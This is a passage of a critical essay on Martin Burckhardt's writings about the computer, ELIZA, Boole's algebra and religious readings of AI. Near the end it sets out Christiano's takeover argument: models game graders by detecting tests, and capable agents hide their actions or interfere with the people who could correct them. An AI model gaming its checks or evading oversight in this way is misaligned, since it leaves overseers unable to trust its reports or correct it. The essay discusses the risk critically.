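Burckhardt also says that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the programming language Lisp, but he wrote it in MAD, using SLIP, his own set of list-processing functions, as Shrager (2024) explains in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*. The mistake is common. A programmer named Cosell soon wrote a near-copy in Lisp, and this copy spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), it misled the whole field for fifty years, and nobody saw the original code again until 2021. Weizenbaum is unlikely to have misnamed his own language, so Burckhardt probably added this detail from common knowledge, unless he misheard "SLIP".

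Burckhardt calls ELIZA little more than a paraphrasing machine. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that it was a sophisticated platform, and Shrager says Weizenbaum built it to study how people interpret and misinterpret each other. Even the famous published conversation contains more than paraphrase. When the user types only "Bullies", the program returns to a remark she made about her boyfriend near the start.

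The same conversation supports Burckhardt's explanation better than the secretary's behaviour does. He attributes her behaviour to transference, which Freud observed in patients who directed feelings about a parent at their analyst. The user in the published conversation tells the program that it is like her father in some ways, and soon afterwards that it is afraid of her. However, Berry and Ciston found differing versions in the archives and suspect that Weizenbaum combined several conversations. The user may not have been his secretary, and Berry and Ciston have discussed whether she was fictional.

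Burckhardt extends the term "transference" to Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a superintelligence, but overestimating a program is different from having feelings towards it. Some psychiatrists in the 1960s overestimated DOCTOR, believing it could be developed to automate therapy. The secretary knew what the program was and did not overestimate it. If her response was transference, this knowledge did not prevent it, which counts against Burckhardt's claim at the end of the lecture that the "demon" of AI loses its power as soon as people become aware of it.

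### What follows from x² = x?

Burckhardt's most ambitious argument about the self starts from a piece of algebra by George Boole, the English mathematician whose logic underlies digital circuits. Zero and one are the only ordinary numbers that stay the same when multiplied by themselves. Such a number satisfies x² = x, which can be rewritten as x(x − 1) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so x must be 0 or 1.

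Higher powers of x also equal x, because x³ = x² · x = x · x = x, and repeating this step gives x = xⁿ, which Burckhardt calls the basic formula of everything digital. The formula restricts x to 0 and 1 only if it holds for every n, or at least for n = 2, since x³ = x also has the solution −1. The blog post *Rough Thoughts about Boole and (x)(1-x)(1+x)=0* (2011) recounts that Boole noticed x³ = x factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x) = 0 and rejected it as a basis for logic because he had no interpretation for 1 + x.

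Burckhardt says that Boole published the formula xⁿ = x in 1854, after asking what zero and one have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole* places the formula in Boole's book of 1847 and says that he replaced it with x² = x in 1854. Boole's x first stood for an act of selection and later for a class of things. If someone selects the red things from a box and then selects the red things from those, the second selection changes nothing. Zero and one entered his system as the only numbers that obey the same law. In Boole's logic, the law applies to any class, such as the class of sheep.

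The argument is mathematical up to this point, but Burckhardt then translates the formula into "I am someone else, I am superfluous, I am a population", and announces the end of the original, of identity and of authenticity. To do this, he replaces x with a person and treats n as a number of copies, and neither step is mathematics. Boole's equation means almost the opposite, because x multiplied by itself any number of times is still x. A population requires addition, but Boole used the plus sign only for classes with no members in common, so "sheep plus sheep" has no meaning in his system. The equation loosely fits "I am superfluous", because every x after the first makes no difference, but it gives no reason to say "I am someone else".

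Burckhardt's point about files doesn't need the formula x² = x. A digital file is a sequence of distinct symbols, so a computer can copy it exactly and check the copy for errors, whereas a copy of an analogue tape is always a little worse than the tape. Once two files match, nothing in their contents shows which came first. Exact copying also works with digits other than 0 and 1. In 1958 engineers at Moscow State University built the Setun, a computer whose digits were −1, 0 and 1. Minus one does not satisfy x² = x, but a machine can copy it just as exactly.

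It is roughly true that files no longer have an original, though this is less new than it sounds. Readers of a printed novel don't think their copy is a forgery just because the manuscript is in an archive. Authenticity hasn't disappeared, since a listener can still ask who played on a recording and whether anyone altered it.

None of this applies to people. In the Vienna lecture, Burckhardt concedes that the formula may not apply to him "as a natural person", but the 2025 lecture omits this caveat. To extend the formula to people, he would need the premise that a person is information. The roboticist Hans Moravec believed this and expected people to copy their minds into machines, while Burckhardt treats such hopes of immortality as a symptom. Weizenbaum's objection to Moravec also applies here: each person is the result of a particular history, and a replica would have a different one.

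### The museum of work

The argument still holds in a more modest form, because people can copy much of what a person does, even if they can't copy the person. In the early 1990s Burckhardt watched a pianist play a piece by Schumann in the studio and leave. The grand piano had stored his finger movements and played the piece again without him. The people in the studio could have changed any note. Burckhardt calls a program a mummified work process, which anyone can run anywhere, and says all digitalised work ends up in a "museum of work". Since our society values people for their work, he sees this as a blow to their sense of who they are.

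Pianists had met such a machine by 1904, when the Welte-Mignon reproducing piano began recording performances on paper rolls. Gustav Mahler played for it. Concert life continued because a roll preserves one performance, not the ability to give the next. AI threatens that ability more directly. The word "museum" has become too mild, because the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did work that nobody had done before and that no museum could have held.

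Burckhardt calls the person who lives among such copies a "dividual", someone who is divisible and networked and who thrives on communication. A singer's cloned voice, for example, can advertise shoes while the singer is asleep. However, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the same word in 1988 for people in Melanesia, who understood themselves as made up of their relationships to others. This self-image arose there without computers, so a digital machine may encourage it but is not its only possible cause.

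He also says that everyone who is glued to a smartphone has long been a cyborg. The word dates from 1960 and originally meant a human being whom technical systems would keep alive in space. Phone users are cyborgs only in a much weaker sense, because they don't need their phones to stay alive. Burckhardt sees nothing wrong with this, except that it conflicts with claims to identity, authenticity and digital sovereignty.

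Whether it does depends on what "authentic" means. An authentic painting is the original one, but an authentic person is sincere, and people can be sincere on the phone. A real conflict arises when a man sends his girlfriend a love letter that a chatbot wrote and lets her think the words are his. The problem is the deception, and he could also have deceived her with a human ghostwriter.

### Self-image or pay?

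Burckhardt mentions the 2023 Hollywood strikes as a response to the way the computer has transformed film-making. Actors demanded consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves, and writers wanted to stop AI from reducing their pay and credits. A screen credit brings both money and recognition, so we can't tell from the strikes which mattered more. Asking the strikers would not help much either, because Burckhardt could treat a complaint about pay as a cover for wounded pride, and an economist could treat a complaint about recognition as a cover for worries about pay.

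A better test would be to guarantee a group of translators their jobs and incomes, then give some of them an AI that does the formatting and others an AI that does the translating. If the second group resisted their AI much more than the first, that would support Burckhardt. If the guarantee made most of the resistance disappear, job security would be the better explanation.

Hobbies come close to such a test, since no wages are at stake. *Man Versus Machine* (2018), by the marketing researchers Eugina Leung, Gabriele Paolacci and Stefano Puntoni, reports six studies of products that automate activities such as cooking and fishing. People who strongly identified with an activity resisted automation that kept them from crediting themselves with the result. As Burckhardt says, self-image can produce resistance even when no job is threatened. But we can't infer from an angler's reluctance to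 buy an automatic rod how much pride matters to a sound engineer who might lose his salary.

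## Why does Burckhardt reject both the technological paradise and the AI apocalypse?

In the autumn 2018 preface to *Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung*, Burckhardt calls the dispute over the computer a quarrel about faith that has little to do with reality. Some people hail the computer as a heavenly Jerusalem and others damn it as an abyss, but he says neither group knows where it came from. When he asks, people usually answer "from the calculating machine" or fall into an embarrassed silence, and many programmers know no better.

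Burckhardt himself sees digitalisation as a *Menschheitsprojekt*, a project of humankind, not something imposed by a higher power. He hopes that people who learn its history will stop seeing it as a "cold demon". But in the same preface he says that nobody has the computer in their grip as they would a hammer, because it is a cathedral of the mind that took centuries to build. If people can make something without controlling it, learning that they made it gives them no particular reason to be calm, a problem Burckhardt never fully resolves.

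### The electrified monks

The book opens with the claim that the internet began in 1746. Burckhardt asks the reader to imagine six hundred monks standing in a field in northern France, joined by iron wire in a circle about 600 metres across. One of them, the abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet, touches a Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. People thought of electricity as a fine fluid, so Nollet wanted to know whether the shock would travel round the circle from one monk to the next. As far as the eye could tell, all the monks twitched at once.

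The experiment did take place, but probably with a third as many monks as Burckhardt describes. IET Archives' *Abbe Jean Antoine Nollet (1700-1770) vs Benjamin Franklin (1706-1790)* (2017) and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 200 literally electrified monks in the service of science* both give 200, in a circle that measured nearly a mile or 1.5 kilometres. Burckhardt's circle would be almost 1.9 kilometres round, so he is closer on the size than on the number of monks. The field he mentions was apparently a Carthusian convent, which Joseph Priestley's 1767 history of electricity places in Paris.

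Burckhardt says that Nollet shocked a company of soldiers in front of the king before the experiment with the monks. ETHW's *Nollet Electrifies Royal Guard* also puts the 180 soldiers first, but IET Archives and heise online say that Louis XV asked for the soldiers after hearing about the monks. People have been changing this story for a long time. In *L'illustration au service de la vulgarisation*, Khantine-Langlois (2020) found nineteenth-century French textbooks in which Nollet shocks 300 guards or a whole regiment, and a Marathi translation with a chain of 150 people.

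Burckhardt is interested in how people reacted to electricity, a force that seemed to abolish distance. It reminded them of an omnipresent God and revived the medieval question of how fast angels travel. Burckhardt then discusses Franz Anton Mesmer, whose patients in Paris held hands around a tub modelled on the Leyden jar. The tub was useless as medicine, but Mesmer's followers turned the free flow of his imaginary fluid into a metaphor for purging a sick society. Burckhardt thinks people do much the same with the computer when they cannot explain it.

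He then replaces the monks with transistors and calls the circle Nollet's "human processor". This comparison suits the telegraph better than the computer. The monks conduct a shock and show that it has arrived, whereas a transistor is a switch that lets one signal turn another on or off, and a computer needs switches to add two numbers. Burckhardt also says the transistors on a 1961 chip were only 0.15 micrometres apart, a scale that engineers did not reach until about forty years later.

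The story does help to show that digitalisation has no single inventor and that nobody planned it. Nollet wanted to measure the speed of electricity and had no network in mind. Yet he could only discover that speed, not choose it, because it is a fact of nature. Burckhardt writes in the preface that the only limits on thought in the digital world are its own, such as a lack of imagination or ignorance of the rules. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, and more imagination will not change this.

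Burckhardt knows that a human project can also be terrible. Horchert (2019), in *Netz aus Paralleluniversen*, quotes his passage on the punch-card departments in Nazi concentration camps, where he says that numbers died instead of individuals. (This is not literally true of most people murdered at Auschwitz, whom the SS killed on arrival without giving them a number.) Burckhardt describes the computer's history as something between nightmare and fairy tale. So he accepts that machines can play a part in a catastrophe, but he objects to treating the machine as a power with a will of its own.

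### The god in the cave

In his 2021 Vienna lecture, Burckhardt asks how people can believe in a god they have made themselves. His example is the Cretan Zeus, which he thinks metalworkers cast from a wax model in about 1500 BC. The casting took a group of skilled people, any of whom could have pointed out that they might give the god a different face tomorrow. According to Burckhardt, they avoided the problem by believing that a higher authority had taught them their craft. The statue became an ideal for the group, and rules that people had invented now seemed to come from heaven. He compares this to a painting by Sigmar Polke that, according to its title, has a black upper right corner because higher beings ordered the artist to paint it that way.

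Burckhardt's main evidence is a myth in which the goddess Rhea gives birth to Zeus on Mount Ida. Sacred bees feed the child in a cave where a great fire breaks out every year. Some warriors paint their faces with plaster, put on armour and go to see what is happening. The bees attack, and the men turn into birds as they see the god in his swaddling clothes. Since bees make wax, plaster makes the mould and fire melts the metal, Burckhardt concludes that the story describes a foundry.

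The version that survives in Antoninus Liberalis, a Greek author of perhaps the second century AD, is less helpful. His thieves dress in bronze, without plaster, to steal the honey, and the bronze splits from their bodies when they see the swaddling clothes. The plaster may come from another myth, in which the Titans whiten their faces before they kill the child Dionysus. Bees, bronze and fire still suggest lost-wax casting, but they don't describe the method without the plaster. Metalworkers in the Near East had also been using lost-wax casting for more than two thousand years by 1500 BC, so the technique alone can't explain why metaphysics began in Greece.

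The makers did not need to forget anything, either. The Book of Isaiah mocks a carpenter who cooks his dinner over half a log and prays to the other half. The travel writer Pausanias saw an inscription naming the sculptor, Phidias, on the giant statue of Zeus at Olympia, the most famous Zeus in Greece. Visitors knew who had made the statue and still believed in the god it represented.

### Immortality and superintelligence

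Burckhardt thinks people got the idea of eternal life from statues that outlived their makers. He sees the same idea in transhumanists' hope of overcoming death through technology. He calls the promises of AI "chiliastic", after the Christian belief in a coming thousand-year kingdom. His example in the 2025 lecture is Ray Kurzweil's dream of a superintelligence.

Other writers have noticed the resemblance. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream, shared by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, in which technology frees the mind from the mortal body. The philosopher Claudia Paganini argues that AI is becoming a new deity, though not one she believes in herself, and has received death threats for this thesis, according to an interview in *KI* (2026).

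Kurzweil knows that people build computers, since he built some of the early machines that read printed text aloud. But he describes the acceleration of technology as a law and expects it to continue whoever does the work. Burckhardt's diagnosis is useful here because nobody has to answer for progress if it is a law of nature, but if people are making it happen, we can ask them why.

Burckhardt uses religious language as freely as anyone he criticises. In 2017 he and Dirk Höfer published a short book in English, *All and Nothing: A Digital Apocalypse*. The publisher's description begins with a parody of St John's Gospel, "In the beginning was the Zero", and the version on BookCurl quotes Burckhardt and Höfer's own phrase for the book, "a theology for the digital world". Reviewing it in 2018, Ackerberg-Hastings found it "long on complaints" and recommended it to people who enjoy late-night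 pub conversations with a world-weary friend. Nobody would conclude from the subtitle that Burckhardt expects the Last Judgement, and he should be equally careful when interpreting other people's metaphors.

### Why people predict the end

Burckhardt explains visions of doom differently from visions of paradise, drawing on his essay about how end-time thinking works, published in *Lettre* in winter 2020 and summarised in the Vienna lecture. In the second century BC, he says, Greek culture promised Jews that art and philosophy could make them free citizens of a wider world. The upper classes accepted enthusiastically, while more conservative people lower down experienced the offer as foreign rule. Unable to defeat the Greeks, they adopted what was powerful about Greek culture, the authority of writing, and made it holy. Whatever they could not accept became the devil. Burckhardt thinks apocalyptic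 literature grew out of this conflict, which he compares to the present division between people rooted in one place and people at home anywhere.

Historians also connect Jewish apocalypses with foreign rule, and the Book of Daniel took its final form during the persecution that set off the Maccabean revolt. But Burckhardt traces the conflict to the Greek alphabet. Jews had by then been writing for centuries with an alphabet closely related to the Phoenician one that the Greeks had borrowed, so alphabetic writing was less obviously new to them than the soldiers and taxes of foreign rule.

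On this theory, people predict the end of the world when a new order overwhelms them. This does not describe Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to create modern neural networks and won a Nobel Prize for it, though it may describe some opponents of AI. In October 2025, Stanley and Burckhardt's *Post Mortem II* accused Hinton of conjuring a "dys-utopian race toward civilizational collapse". It called this "a kind of embarrassment of thought" and complained that it makes people overlook the computer's eighteenth-century roots.

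Hinton is unlikely to overlook the computer's origins, since George Boole was his great-great-grandfather. The age of an idea also does not affect what a machine built on it will do. Stanley and Burckhardt do not discuss Hinton's reasons in the note, so the note works as a complaint about the public mood but not as a reply to him.

Burckhardt also calls the prophecy of doom the "Infocalypse". In the lecture that Ex nihilo published in November 2025, he says that people proclaim it when their attempts at digital sovereignty fail, and he takes the word to mean the end of humanity. The technologist Aviv Ovadya, who popularised the word, had the narrower fear that people would no longer be able to tell real reports from fabricated ones. Burckhardt expresses a similar worry in the 2018 preface, where he compares "reality" to a Potemkin village that produces more and more fake news.

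### What Burckhardt expects

Burckhardt does expect life to change. In the 2025 lecture he calls the automation of film-making "a matter of inevitability" and thinks it will affect the whole industry, from extras and set designers to orchestras and dubbing actors. Work loses its economic value once a program can repeat it anywhere. He says the political consequences could be as profound as those of the wheelwork automaton, which in his view caused a crisis of faith in the Middle Ages. He already sees signs of this in a politics of resentment whose followers want to make things "Great Again". He compares them to Don Quixote, except that they attack processors instead of windmills.

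"Inevitability" is an odd word from someone who insists that no higher power imposed digitalisation. In Vienna he even called the universal machine a "collective destiny". He may mean that competition will force companies to automate, which is plausible, but people can still bargain over the terms. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The medieval comparison is also too loose to serve as a forecast. Burckhardt's automaton spread in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and the Reformation began in 1517, so the parallel could put the crisis as early as next year or as late as the twenty-fourth century.

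Burckhardt is much more cheerful about art. He says medieval thinkers ranked signs by their closeness to God, with thought first, then speech, then images, and finally the traces people leave in the world. The Renaissance raised the status of the image, and Leonardo da Vinci looked down on music because it fades away. Burckhardt believes thought and language are returning to the top now that someone can type a description and get a film. He wants AI to do "what the Renaissance did for our culture".

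That is an ambition more than a prediction, and he has held it since at least 2014, when he published *Digitale Renaissance*. He has also written about the future in a novel, *Score* (2015), and he ended the 2018 history with an epilogue, "In the Year 2046", in which he asks whether he dreamed it. His hope is more modest than Kurzweil's, because the Renaissance, whose printers also published handbooks for witch-hunters, was no paradise.

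### The greater danger

Burckhardt thinks society's confusion is "far more dangerous" than anything people fear from AI. His example is the wish to restrict free speech on the internet in the name of digital sovereignty. He connects this idea with Carl Schmitt, the jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of emergency. He finds it alarming that so few people notice the contradiction.

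In European politics, though, digital sovereignty usually means depending less on American and Chinese suppliers of software, chips and cloud services. A government can want that without restricting what anyone says. Burckhardt names no law or politician in the lecture, so it is hard to know which restrictions he has in mind. He also gives no reason for ranking the dangers as he does. Parliaments can repeal a bad speech law, but it is far less clear that anyone could undo the outcomes that worry Hinton.

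The preface, the two lectures and the October note contain no proposal for regulating AI or making it safe. In Vienna, Burckhardt offered "psychoanalysis of our institutions", and in 2025 his remedy was again awareness. The digital school system he imagines in *Blackbox Psychotope* is a policy idea, but it concerns education. His latest essays in the Lettre archive are about the history of capitalism (autumn 2025) and the attention economy (summer 2026). The lack of proposals for AI follows from his view of it as a mirror, which gives him no reason to ask how to control it.

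### Can a symptom be right?

A belief can resemble religion and still be true. The physicists who built the atomic bomb named their first test Trinity, and Robert Oppenheimer later said it had reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad Gita. Even an excellent 1945 essay on the apocalyptic imagination of physicists would not have helped readers judge the bomb's power.

Freud saw this problem more clearly than Burckhardt does. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief that people hold because they wish it were true, even though it may be true. A girl of modest background may imagine that a prince will come and marry her, and this has occasionally happened. Freud thought it much less likely that a Messiah would bring a golden age, but he had to judge that from the evidence rather than from the wish. Burckhardt can explain why people find superintelligence attractive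 or terrifying, but this does not show whether anyone can build it.

Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, shows that one can accept most of the diagnosis and still take the fear seriously. He describes the debate about AI as a form of gnosis, an ancient kind of religious thought about a fallen world and its rescue, and notes that admirers and enemies of AI agree on its godlike quality. But he considers the fear partly justified. People suspect what they have done to others in the name of efficiency, and are afraid that machines will treat them the same way. They also have good reason to doubt that the owners of powerful technology will use it for everyone's benefit. (Hayner borrows Burckhardt's phrase "machine of world domination" for today's algorithms, although in *Philosophy of the Machine 12* the chapter of that name deals with medieval Europe.)

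Paul Christiano's warning is harder for Burckhardt to reject. Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

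The argument for an AI takeover starts from an ordinary training problem. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing good code, or by writing code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. If the grader can't distinguish the two, training reinforces both. A more capable model has more ways to mislead the grader, and one that acts on its own for days might do better by hiding its actions or interfering with the people who could correct it. Gaming of simple tests is well documented, but the takeover is a forecast, and its three-year date is the most uncertain part.

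Burckhardt's diagnosis hardly applies to this argument. Christiano doesn't assume that the machine is a god, or conscious, or even wiser than people. Nor has he forgotten that people made it, because the whole problem, in his argument, is how they make it. Burckhardt could point out that prophets have always liked to name a date, which is a fair reason to examine the three years closely. But Christiano's date can at least be tested. If nothing has happened by the end of 2029, that will count against his judgement, though it won't refute him, since a high risk can fail to materialise.

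Burckhardt's denial that AI has goals would be a more relevant objection if it held for systems like the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His own theory of machines also gives him a reason to listen to Christiano, because he has argued for thirty years that people build machines whose effects they neither foresee nor control. It is strange, then, that he treats a warning about loss of control as a symptom.

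People who predict disaster do not always sink into resentment either. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) addressed the readers of a Swedish magazine, using the title to demand limits on AI development as soon as possible. He treats the race as something people are doing and could stop. That is closer to the idea of a human project than Burckhardt's talk of inevitability.

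In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also reject both extremes, but for different reasons. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive more slowly because people and organisations have to change first. A hospital, for instance, can buy a diagnostic program in a week and then spend years working out who is liable for its mistakes. They also take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

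This position has advantages over Burckhardt's. It does not require AI to be mediocre, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not count against it, and researchers can test it by measuring how fast organisations change. Burckhardt also thinks that institutions lag behind the machine, but he told his Vienna audience that they are the wreckage of a doomed world that people cling to to keep their heads above water. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

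Their argument does not refute Christiano's warning either. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts offers little protection against a failure inside an AI company, where developers start using new models almost immediately. But a hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails will be better off whether or not Christiano is right.
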